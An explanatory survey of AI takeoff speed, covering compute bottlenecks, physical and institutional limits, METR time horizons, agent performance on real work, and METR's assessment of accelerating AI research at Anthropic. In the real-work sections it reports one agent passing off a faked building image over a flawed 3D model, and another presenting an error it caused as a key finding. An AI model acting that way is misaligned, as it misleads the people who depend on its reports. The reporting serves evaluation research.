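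Forethought also doubts that factories are a useful comparison. Studies of manufacturing measure what happens when a firm hires more workers, not when all its workers become cleverer or think faster. In a survey, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one. The amount of labour per machine in the manufacturing data also typically varies only about twofold, while an explosion would increase the amount of thinking per chip many thousands of times. The formula can't be trusted that far outside its evidence, whether the value of σ is optimistic or pessimistic.

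Agents might avoid experiments that need a lot of compute. They could improve the harness, produce better training data, or use small models to find ideas that also work in large ones. An explosion would need only one of these approaches to keep working. Forethought concludes that σ probably lies between about 0.83 and 1, so a shortage of chips would do little to stop the early stages but could stop the later ones. It estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute would grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

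A shortage of chips for training is harder to overcome. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many of the best algorithms of recent years help large training runs much more than small ones. If this is generally true of algorithms, agents might discover excellent methods that bring little benefit until the company has bigger computers. But researchers may have found methods that suit large computers only because companies kept building larger ones, and agents with a fixed number of chips could look for methods that don't need larger computers.

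Ho and Whitfill think experiments could settle more of this than further modelling. A company could give randomly chosen teams different amounts of computing power and see how many useful ideas each produced. It could also check how often a method that works in a small model still works in a large one. As an easier first step, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

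### From ability to effects on the world

A software explosion would be a takeoff in ability, not yet in economic output. If it took about a year, as *AI 2027* predicted, it would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale.

AI systems that get better at AI research might not improve equally at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce things that people value. Only narrow capabilities have to feed back into the loop. A computer can check within hours whether a new algorithm trains a model faster, but it may take years to find out whether a new treatment helps patients or a new law works. An explosion could therefore bring rapid advances in mathematics and programming while much other work changed slowly.

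Broad ability would then have to reach hospitals, factories and other places outside the data centre. The money that agents earned there could buy more chips, which would strengthen the original loop.

The balance of power could shift well before growth statistics did. Ho and Whitfill warn that if companies concentrate on automating their own research, AI could improve rapidly before most of the world knew about it. A company or government might then have far better AI than anyone else while the wider economy still looked much the same.

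## The view that the physical world and institutions set the pace

Better AI inside a data centre would still have to change things outside it, and some writers think this would be slow however clever the AI became. In *Thinkism* (2008), the technology writer Kevin Kelly asked readers to suppose that a smarter-than-human AI appears on the web on 12 February 2045, the futurist Ray Kurzweil's 97th birthday. Kelly's answer was that "not much" would happen the next day. In the scenario he was mocking, the AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, spends a few more hours working out how artificial proteins fold, and emails rush orders to laboratories. Two days later a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine, which builds more advanced machines.

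Thinkism is Kelly's word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He disagreed, arguing that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading everything biologists have published, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Collecting it requires experiments on living things, which take days, months or years. Likewise, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly accepted that a superhuman AI might well arrive before 2045 and would probably speed up science a good deal, but he denied that it could deliver its results in a day or a year.

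The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, extend this from science to the whole economy. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people decide to use the products, and organisations and laws then adapt. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit and that the whole process takes decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect large changes. They say their argument applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up".

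Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners replaced their steam engines with electric motors and gained little. The large gains came after they rearranged whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

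These examples involve several kinds of delay. Cells take time to grow, a factory owner has to find out by trial which layout works, and a regulator has to agree that a drug is safe. Better thinking can shorten some of these delays much more than others.

### Steps that take a fixed time

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) used the example of clinical trials, which often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. A laboratory can't replace these trials with computation.

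Suppose a ten-year project consists of four years of waiting on physical steps and six years of thinking. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, the six years shrink to about three weeks, but the project still takes just over four years. It has become about 2.5 times faster. If only one of the ten years is physical, the project takes about 13 months, which is about nine times faster. In general, where *p* is the share of the original time that nobody can shorten and *k* is how many times faster the rest becomes:

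speed-up = 1 / (*p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*)

| Share of time that is physical | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.2 times faster overall | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once thinking is ten times faster, the 40% project has almost nothing left to gain from speeding it up further. The shortage of chips for experiments limits AI research in a similar way, since the slow step matters more than the fast one.

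However, the formula treats the physical share as fixed, and better thinking could reduce it. An agent that chose its experiments well might need only half as many, which would cut the four years of waiting to two and make the project nearly five times faster than it was originally. In this example, that would help far more than making the thinking infinitely fast.

The formula also describes only one project. If agents started a hundred such projects together, all of them would finish about four years later. A fixed delay postpones the first results but doesn't limit how many can follow each year. The supply of laboratories, technicians and willing patients does limit that number, but people can increase the supply, and perhaps agents can too.

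Simulation could replace some experiments. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them, so one step of the scenario that Kelly mocked now looks much less fanciful. But AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that scientists had determined in laboratories over about half a century. Kelly had allowed for simulated cells and atoms, but pointed out that someone would still have to test them against real ones. Some things also can't be simulated far ahead. Narayanan's example is a forecast of the weather a year from now, which would be useless because tiny errors in the starting data grow over time.

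These replies apply best to the early stages of a project, when researchers are choosing among thousands of candidates and most of them are bad. They apply less to the final stages, because even if an AI designed a perfect drug on its first attempt, it would still take five years to observe the drug's five-year effects.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Much of the knowledge in organisations is tacit, meaning that employees know how to do things that no document explains. An agent can't learn this by reading. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that developers will have to collect this knowledge industry by industry, and sometimes company by company. Privacy rules and firms' reluctance to share their data would make it harder to learn from many firms at once.

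They compare two systems that both improved through practice. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself for a few hours, and its early mistakes did no harm. Self-driving cars also improved by driving and collecting data, but this took more than two decades. Developers could not safely speed it up by putting huge numbers of cars on the road while they still drove badly.

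Scientific work also depends on practical skills. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett assessed 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's job. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six, including writing articles and grant applications. It was enough for only one of the five most important tasks, which include handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. Their labels are guesses, and some are debatable. For example, they judged that planning and directing studies takes more than abstract reasoning, but an agent could do much of that work from a computer. The list suggests that research needs many different skills, but it is weaker evidence that more than half of the work must be done in a laboratory.

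The same problem can arise in work done entirely on computers. Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it. Delivery includes testing the software, fitting it into a customer's systems and taking responsibility when it fails. Writing the code was perhaps a third of the work, so by the formula above, even instant coding would make the whole job only 1.5 times faster. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, he said that AI already writes most code and that the number of software engineers is still growing.

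Mounk asked whether companies designed around AI from the start might avoid these delays, and Narayanan called this a key point of disagreement with his critics. The objection is strong because a new company has no old habits to change and can record everything its agents do, so less of its knowledge has to be tacit. It would still have to learn what its customers want and which suppliers are reliable, but once one agent had learned these things, it could share its notes with all the others.

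### Permission, liability and trust

Some delays exist because people want to be sure a system is safe before they rely on it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health-software company Epic that was supposed to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It had done well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. It based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to want more evidence than a test score.

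Utah has been testing a way to relax such checks gradually. In December 2025 it launched a pilot in which an AI from the start-up Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. According to Fortune (2026), the state waived certain rules for a year to allow this. The list of 190 eligible drugs excludes drugs such as painkillers and ADHD medicines, and a human doctor must have written the first prescription, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, and the company says it passes doubtful cases to a doctor.

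For the first 250 requests, a doctor has to check the AI's decision before the prescription goes to a pharmacy. In later phases the AI decides by itself, although Drug Topics (2026) reports that a Doctronic doctor will still appear as the prescriber. At five minutes per request, checking 250 requests would take one doctor about 21 hours. Arranging the waiver, collecting a year of results and writing permanent rules take much longer, and a faster AI doesn't shorten any of them.

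Liability is less clear. Drug Topics quotes a pharmacy expert as saying that Doctronic has accepted that it and its doctors are liable for any problems the system causes. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, points out that the company's terms of service disclaim liability for harm. A company can accept responsibility in its dealings with a state and deny it in its contract with patients, so a patient who was harmed might not know which applied. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* adds that nobody has planned an independent evaluation.

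Utah approved a second pilot in April 2026, for psychiatric medicines. PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* describes tighter limits than those on Doctronic. The AI can't change doses or start new prescriptions, and patients must be stable and already have a treatment plan from a psychiatrist. So far, Utah has allowed AI into a new field of medicine without giving it more power over each patient.

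All this supports Narayanan and Kapoor's account, but it also shows why legal limits are less dependable than biological ones. Utah removed a legal obstacle with an agreement, but no agreement can make cells divide faster. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the systems themselves, where better technical design cannot remove them. Their position is therefore partly a recommendation, and a government that wanted a faster transition could reject it.

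The speed of AI adoption is also disputed. Binder (2026) notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that counting users is misleading. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it was involved in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures are more than two years old, but hours are still a better measure of economic effect than the number of users.

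### Why ordinary work may matter more than research

Erdil and Barnett argue that most growth comes from sources other than research, which weakens the hope that automating research is "enough". From 1988 to 2022, American labour productivity grew about 1.9% a year. They estimate that private research and development contributed about 0.2 percentage points of this and public research a similar amount, which together make up roughly a fifth. About half came from giving workers more equipment and buildings, and the rest from things like better management and learning on the job.

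The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Erdil and Barnett therefore expect most revenue from AI to come from ordinary jobs. They argue that AI will be able to do most other work before it can do everything a scientist does. The public would therefore see large-scale automation, and probably large-scale job losses, well before any explosion in science.

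Research probably accounts for more than a fifth of growth. Companies buy new machines partly because researchers have invented better ones, so some of the growth that the statistics credit to equipment comes from research. But a new machine raises output only after someone has built and installed it, which is enough to support Erdil and Barnett's claim about timing. Even so, they think economic growth could become ten or more times as fast as today's once AI can do most jobs.

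### Robots that build robots

If machines could do physical work and build more machines, physical production could accelerate too. In 2025, Forethought called this an industrial explosion. In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide it into three phases. First AI directs human workers, then autonomous machines build copies of themselves, and eventually manufacturers assemble products with atomic precision.

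They think the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software, and discuss the possibility of output doubling every week. Ten weekly doublings would multiply output about a thousandfold. A full year would multiply it more than four quadrillion times, so limits on natural resources would stop the growth long before then. Weekly doubling would also require manufacturing methods that nobody has yet.

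Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), makes a more conservative estimate. He assumes that AI can do all human cognitive work, and can therefore control robots, but that nobody invents any new production technology. He then uses US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. An aluminium smelter, for example, needs electricity, ore and machinery, and the power station that supplies it needs machinery too. From these figures he calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together, with robots and chips added to what they must produce.

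He finds that output could double about once a year, or in well under two years once construction time is included. Today's economy grows far more slowly because a new factory needs workers, who can't be manufactured. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment only replaces things that have worn out. A robot that cost $30,000 and replaced a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work, so its owner would have good reason to buy another.

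A doubling time of one year is close to the fastest that 2017 methods allow, since it assumes that the automated economy reinvests nearly everything. If it reinvested half, output would double every 20 months. Giving up fossil fuels would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. Better production methods would shorten it, and Binder expects AI to find them after the first few doublings.

The start would be much slower because few autonomous robots exist and the machine tools needed to make them are scarce. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double, then two years to double again. In the meantime, investors would compete for machinery and construction workers, and the number of people working in factories might rise.

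He also responds to the bottleneck argument. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. This works when more workers would get the remaining task done faster, but extra people can't shorten the wait for concrete to set or for a trial to finish.

Binder expects regulation to slow the build-out but not prevent it, because places that allowed robots would soon be much richer than places that banned them. This argument is more convincing for steelworks than for hospitals. A steelworks can move to a country with looser rules and export its steel, but a hospital treating patients in Utah can only offer treatment that is legal there.

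### Which kinds of takeoff survive

This view counts most strongly against scenarios in which an AI becomes superhuman and remakes the physical world within days. It also makes a fast takeoff unlikely by Christiano's output test. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, growth may never become fast enough to count as a takeoff. Binder forecasts much faster growth, but his scenario would probably still count as a slow takeoff, because output would take several years to double before it began doubling annually. This comparison is approximate because his figures measure physical production, not the market value of all output.

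Lifting a long ban on useful AI all at once could make growth more abrupt, but building the factories would still take years by Binder's estimate.

Limits set by the physical world and institutions don't rule out a takeoff by Bostrom's definition or Good's intelligence explosion, because both concern ability and not output. Kelly assumed that superhuman AI would arrive, and disputed only what it could do afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor have separate doubts about superintelligence. They think that at most tasks people using AI will keep up with AI working alone, and that nobody will ever forecast elections much better than skilled human teams with simple tools. If they are wrong about that, slow hospitals and factories will not stop AI from becoming far more capable inside a data centre. They acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

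Slow adoption also offers little protection from people, or agents, who intend harm. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, note that an attacker does not have to go through organisational adoption. They think a biological attack would still require materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, which gives governments several places to intervene. A cyberattack depends far less on physical materials and equipment, and many schools, hospitals and power grids have weak defences against one.

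## How well agents complete tasks on computers

Jobs that need only a computer are the fairest test of whether an agent can do a task as well as it can talk about it, because its failures can't be blamed on slow factories or regulators. A model may explain bookkeeping perfectly in a chat window and still lose track of the invoices halfway through a real set of accounts. Until that stops happening, a business owner will have to supervise its work.

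### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of what agents can do is the time horizon, from the testing nonprofit METR. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to finish it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR times people and tests agents on the same tasks. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. An agent attempts each task six times, with much the same instructions and tools as the professionals. Software scores the attempts,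 and reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated.

METR then fits a curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer. One way to write the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *k* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the agent has a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance.

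A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, measured by how long they take people, not how long the agent can work without help. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The human times come from people new to the project. An employee who already knew the code might need much less than two hours for a "two-hour" task, so the horizon overstates how well agents compare with experienced staff.

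### From 30 seconds to 16 hours

Most of these estimates come from Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Nearly 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
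| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

METR's March 2026 estimate for Mythos Preview is near the limit of what the test can measure, and METR warns that its set of tasks gives unreliable figures above 16 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Naam, reports that the same model managed tasks of about four hours at 80% success. Newer models are stronger, and Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that the best available can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. However, Todd extrapolated this from Anthropic's own index of model ability.

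If we take the Mythos figures as exactly 16 and four hours, *k* in the formula is 1. The curve then gives a 94% chance of success on a one-hour task and 29% on a task that fills a 40-hour week. It reaches 99% only for tasks of about ten minutes or less, but that estimate extrapolates well beyond the evidence. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

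The figures for long tasks are rough too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the task set has few very long tasks and that METR had to guess how long a person would need for many of them. In the version METR (2026) released in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more.

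The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the horizon had been doubling every seven months, and perhaps every four months from 2024. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, such as on tasks that some people had failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less stable, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

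However, each doubling of the time horizon may not reflect the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI models. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth on METR's chart probably required little improvement in the models.

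Forecasters care about the doubling time because a takeoff driven by agents would require agents that can handle very long projects. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is seven doublings from 16 hours. Agents would reach that length in a little over two years if each doubling took four months, or in about four years if each took seven months.

### Why 80% is so much harder than 50%

Suppose an agent must get all 100 steps of a job right, and it gets each step right 99% of the time. Its chance of finishing the job is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, the chance is about 90%.

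| Reliability per step | Steps it can take with a 50% chance of no mistake | With an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

An agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes per step can complete jobs about ten times as long with the same chance of success. This may be why time horizons have grown so fast while the models' individual answers seem to improve only gradually. A person chatting with a model barely notices whether it is right 99% or 99.9% of the time, but an agent that must get 100 steps in a row right will finish about 37% of its jobs at the first rate and about 90% at the second.

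By the same arithmetic, an agent that slips at a constant rate should have an 80% horizon about a third as long as its 50% horizon. The measured gaps are wider, so a constant rate of slips can't account for them. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was four times its 80% horizon, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that Opus 4.5's horizon was four hours and 49 minutes at 50% but 27 minutes at 80%, an almost elevenfold difference.

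The rest of the gap probably comes from differences between tasks of the same length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. To raise its success rate from 50% to 80% on tasks of this length, a model has to learn kinds of work it can't do at all, as well as make fewer mistakes.

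Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that a chart built on it ignores reliability. The objection is fair for any job that an agent does without supervision, but it matters less when the agent can easily make several attempts and somebody can recognise a good one. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts would produce at least one success 97% of the time, though more attempts don't help with tasks the agent always fails.

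Agents can also notice and repair their mistakes. An agent that makes a mistake in one step out of 100 but catches nine of every ten mistakes is in effect 99.9% reliable at each step. In programming, automated tests catch many of these mistakes. Very few of METR's tasks penalize a single mistake, as METR admits in a passage quoted in Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, a critique that also calls the tasks contrived and the sample of human testers small and biased. An agent that writes a wrong line of code in a test can try again, but it can't take back an email sent to the wrong customer.

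### When people judge the work

METR's original tasks all have answers that software can score. When METR had people judge agents' work as a whole, performance dropped substantially. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at code. When asked to design new tests of AI, they produced nothing METR's staff considered useful.

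In October, Epoch AI tested six models as agents on 11 tasks from its own staff's jobs, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It scored each task against the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% means that Epoch would be happy to hand the task over to the agent.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. This doesn't mean they did 65% of the job, because they may have met the easier requirements, and a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try.

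In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models. Again, none of the six met the standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did match a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. If the two rounds are comparable, Fable improved by 17 points in less than a month.

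Most of the faults were errors of judgement. Models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main finding. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a chart too cluttered to read. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities.

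That last mistake is a good example of an agent talking better than it acts. The agent ran the experiment and wrote it up fluently, but the write-up was wrong because the agent hadn't noticed its error. An automated researcher that did this unsupervised would carry the false finding into the next experiment.

The same model's benchmark scores look very different:

| Test | What the score measures | GPT-6 Astra |
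|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics problems | 98% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar puzzle games | 99.9% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Tasks in ordinary computer programs | 72.6% |
| Epoch's October test | Requirements for an employee's work | 65%, with no task up to standard |

The first two results come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. On OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI also reports that the model took roughly 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. The percentages measure different things, so the 33-point gap between 98% and 65% has no exact meaning. But a mathematics problem has a precise statement and a checkable answer, whereas a research article has neither, and much of the writer's job is deciding what it should be about.

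Agents lag further behind people on paid freelance work, but they are improving quickly. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and web design, worth $144,000 in total. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5, an earlier version of Fable 5.2, produced work at least as good as the paid professional's on 15.8% of the projects. When the index began eight months earlier, the best agent had done so on 2.5%.

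People have to judge the agents' work, because AI judges are far too generous. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that an AI judge scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, while its 3D model was flawed. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect it, which agents do badly. Epoch found a related weakness in November, when AI models preferred their own work to better work by people.

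Agents perform extremely well in some fields. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. Hacking gives fast feedback, since an intruder finds out at once whether a password works, whereas an agent drafting a research plan may wait months to learn whether the plan was any good.

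### More code, but not as many more releases

Companies use agents most for programming, so programming shows what happens when agents and people work together every day. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The study counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code.

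The company reached its target ten months after the order. Developers' pull requests rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with practice, doubling after roughly nine months. The gain was 1.5-fold in a stricter comparison that accounted for changes affecting everyone in the same month. He and his colleagues consider this strong evidence that AI caused an increase, but say they can't determine its exact size.

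Developers reverted no larger a share of the changes than before, so the extra code wasn't obviously worse. But each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to check. Automated tools soon reviewed more of them than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment. With less human scrutiny, faults that take years to cause trouble would be easier to miss.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. With a 180% increase, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before.

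The difference is between output, such as pull requests, and outcome, which is whatever changes for the people who use the program. More code may not help them if it's waiting for review and testing, or if it adds features nobody wanted. Narayanan's rough estimate that writing code is a third of a software engineer's work also fits these numbers. If that third became 2.8 times faster and nothing else changed, the whole job would speed up by 27%. The match may be luck, since coding activity isn't the same as the speed of writing code.

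Slow growth in downloads is weaker evidence about a takeoff than about the software market. People have only so much time to try new programs, but an AI company that writes tools for its own researchers already has users. The company would still have to review the code, test it and decide what to build.

### What would settle the disagreement

Sceptics can cite the 11 tasks at Epoch as evidence that agents still can't do the job, while believers can cite the progress since 2022, when the best agents couldn't manage a one-minute programming task. To settle the disagreement, researchers need to know whether performance on real work is following benchmark performance after a delay or falling further behind it.

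Researchers could test agents on several hundred real jobs that customers had already paid people to do, ranging from an hour to a month in length. The agents would work without help, and customers would decide whether to accept the work without knowing who had done it. The researchers would fit METR's curve to the share of jobs accepted, publish the time horizons at 50% and 95% success, and repeat the test with each new generation of models.

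OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports rising success on research tasks inside the company. Naam estimates that the 80% horizon on these tasks is about 33 times shorter than benchmarks predict, a gap of about five doublings. If the horizon for real work also doubled every four months, it would reach today's benchmark level in about 20 months, and real work would only lag benchmarks by that long. But Naam believes the gap is widening. If the repeated tests confirmed this across many kinds of work, forecasters would have to stop using benchmark horizons to predict when a takeoff would happen.

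## Whether agents are already speeding up AI research

An agent that can't do a researcher's whole job may still make the researcher faster. If faster researchers then build better agents, the feedback loop that forecasters describe has already started, though it may be weak. Until late 2026, outsiders had to judge its strength mostly from what AI companies chose to disclose. In November, METR published an assessment of Anthropic based on internal data, and OpenAI published new figures on its own agents' performance.

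### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Their effort equalled that of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The METR staff interviewed about 15 employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of staff numbers and computing, and surveys of how much AI helped each team. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that they hadn't expected to find much acceleration.

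METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the company made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025.

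METR's overall judgement allows a slightly wider range than that interval. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 times or 3 times.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then without AI the company would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace, so AI would be making its research about 1.7 times as fast.

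The speedup comes mostly from people working with AI assistants. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by helping them, and METR concluded that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. But researchers described "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of chips, data or new algorithms, and found no significant ones. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its view changed several times as it received more detailed information.

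### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any information that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks and the estimates of algorithmic progress. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say when they depended on evidence readers can't see.

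Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what caused the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster. Naam called the redactions irresponsible and pointed out that OpenAI had released much better data.

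McCandlish's reason is plausible, but the public still has to rely on METR alone for much of the case. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and it disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

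In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that readers with access to the private version saw a central estimate just below two and a statement that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

The figure mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's Cotra went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, saying that, from her reading of the November assessment, Anthropic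 had already passed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

### Other estimates from similar data

The 1.9 depends on which models the analysis includes and where it places the change in speed. METR and others have tried several alternatives:

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's range across different methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
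| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic, in its technical document on Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| dprkay, with a one-off jump as well | 1.63 times |

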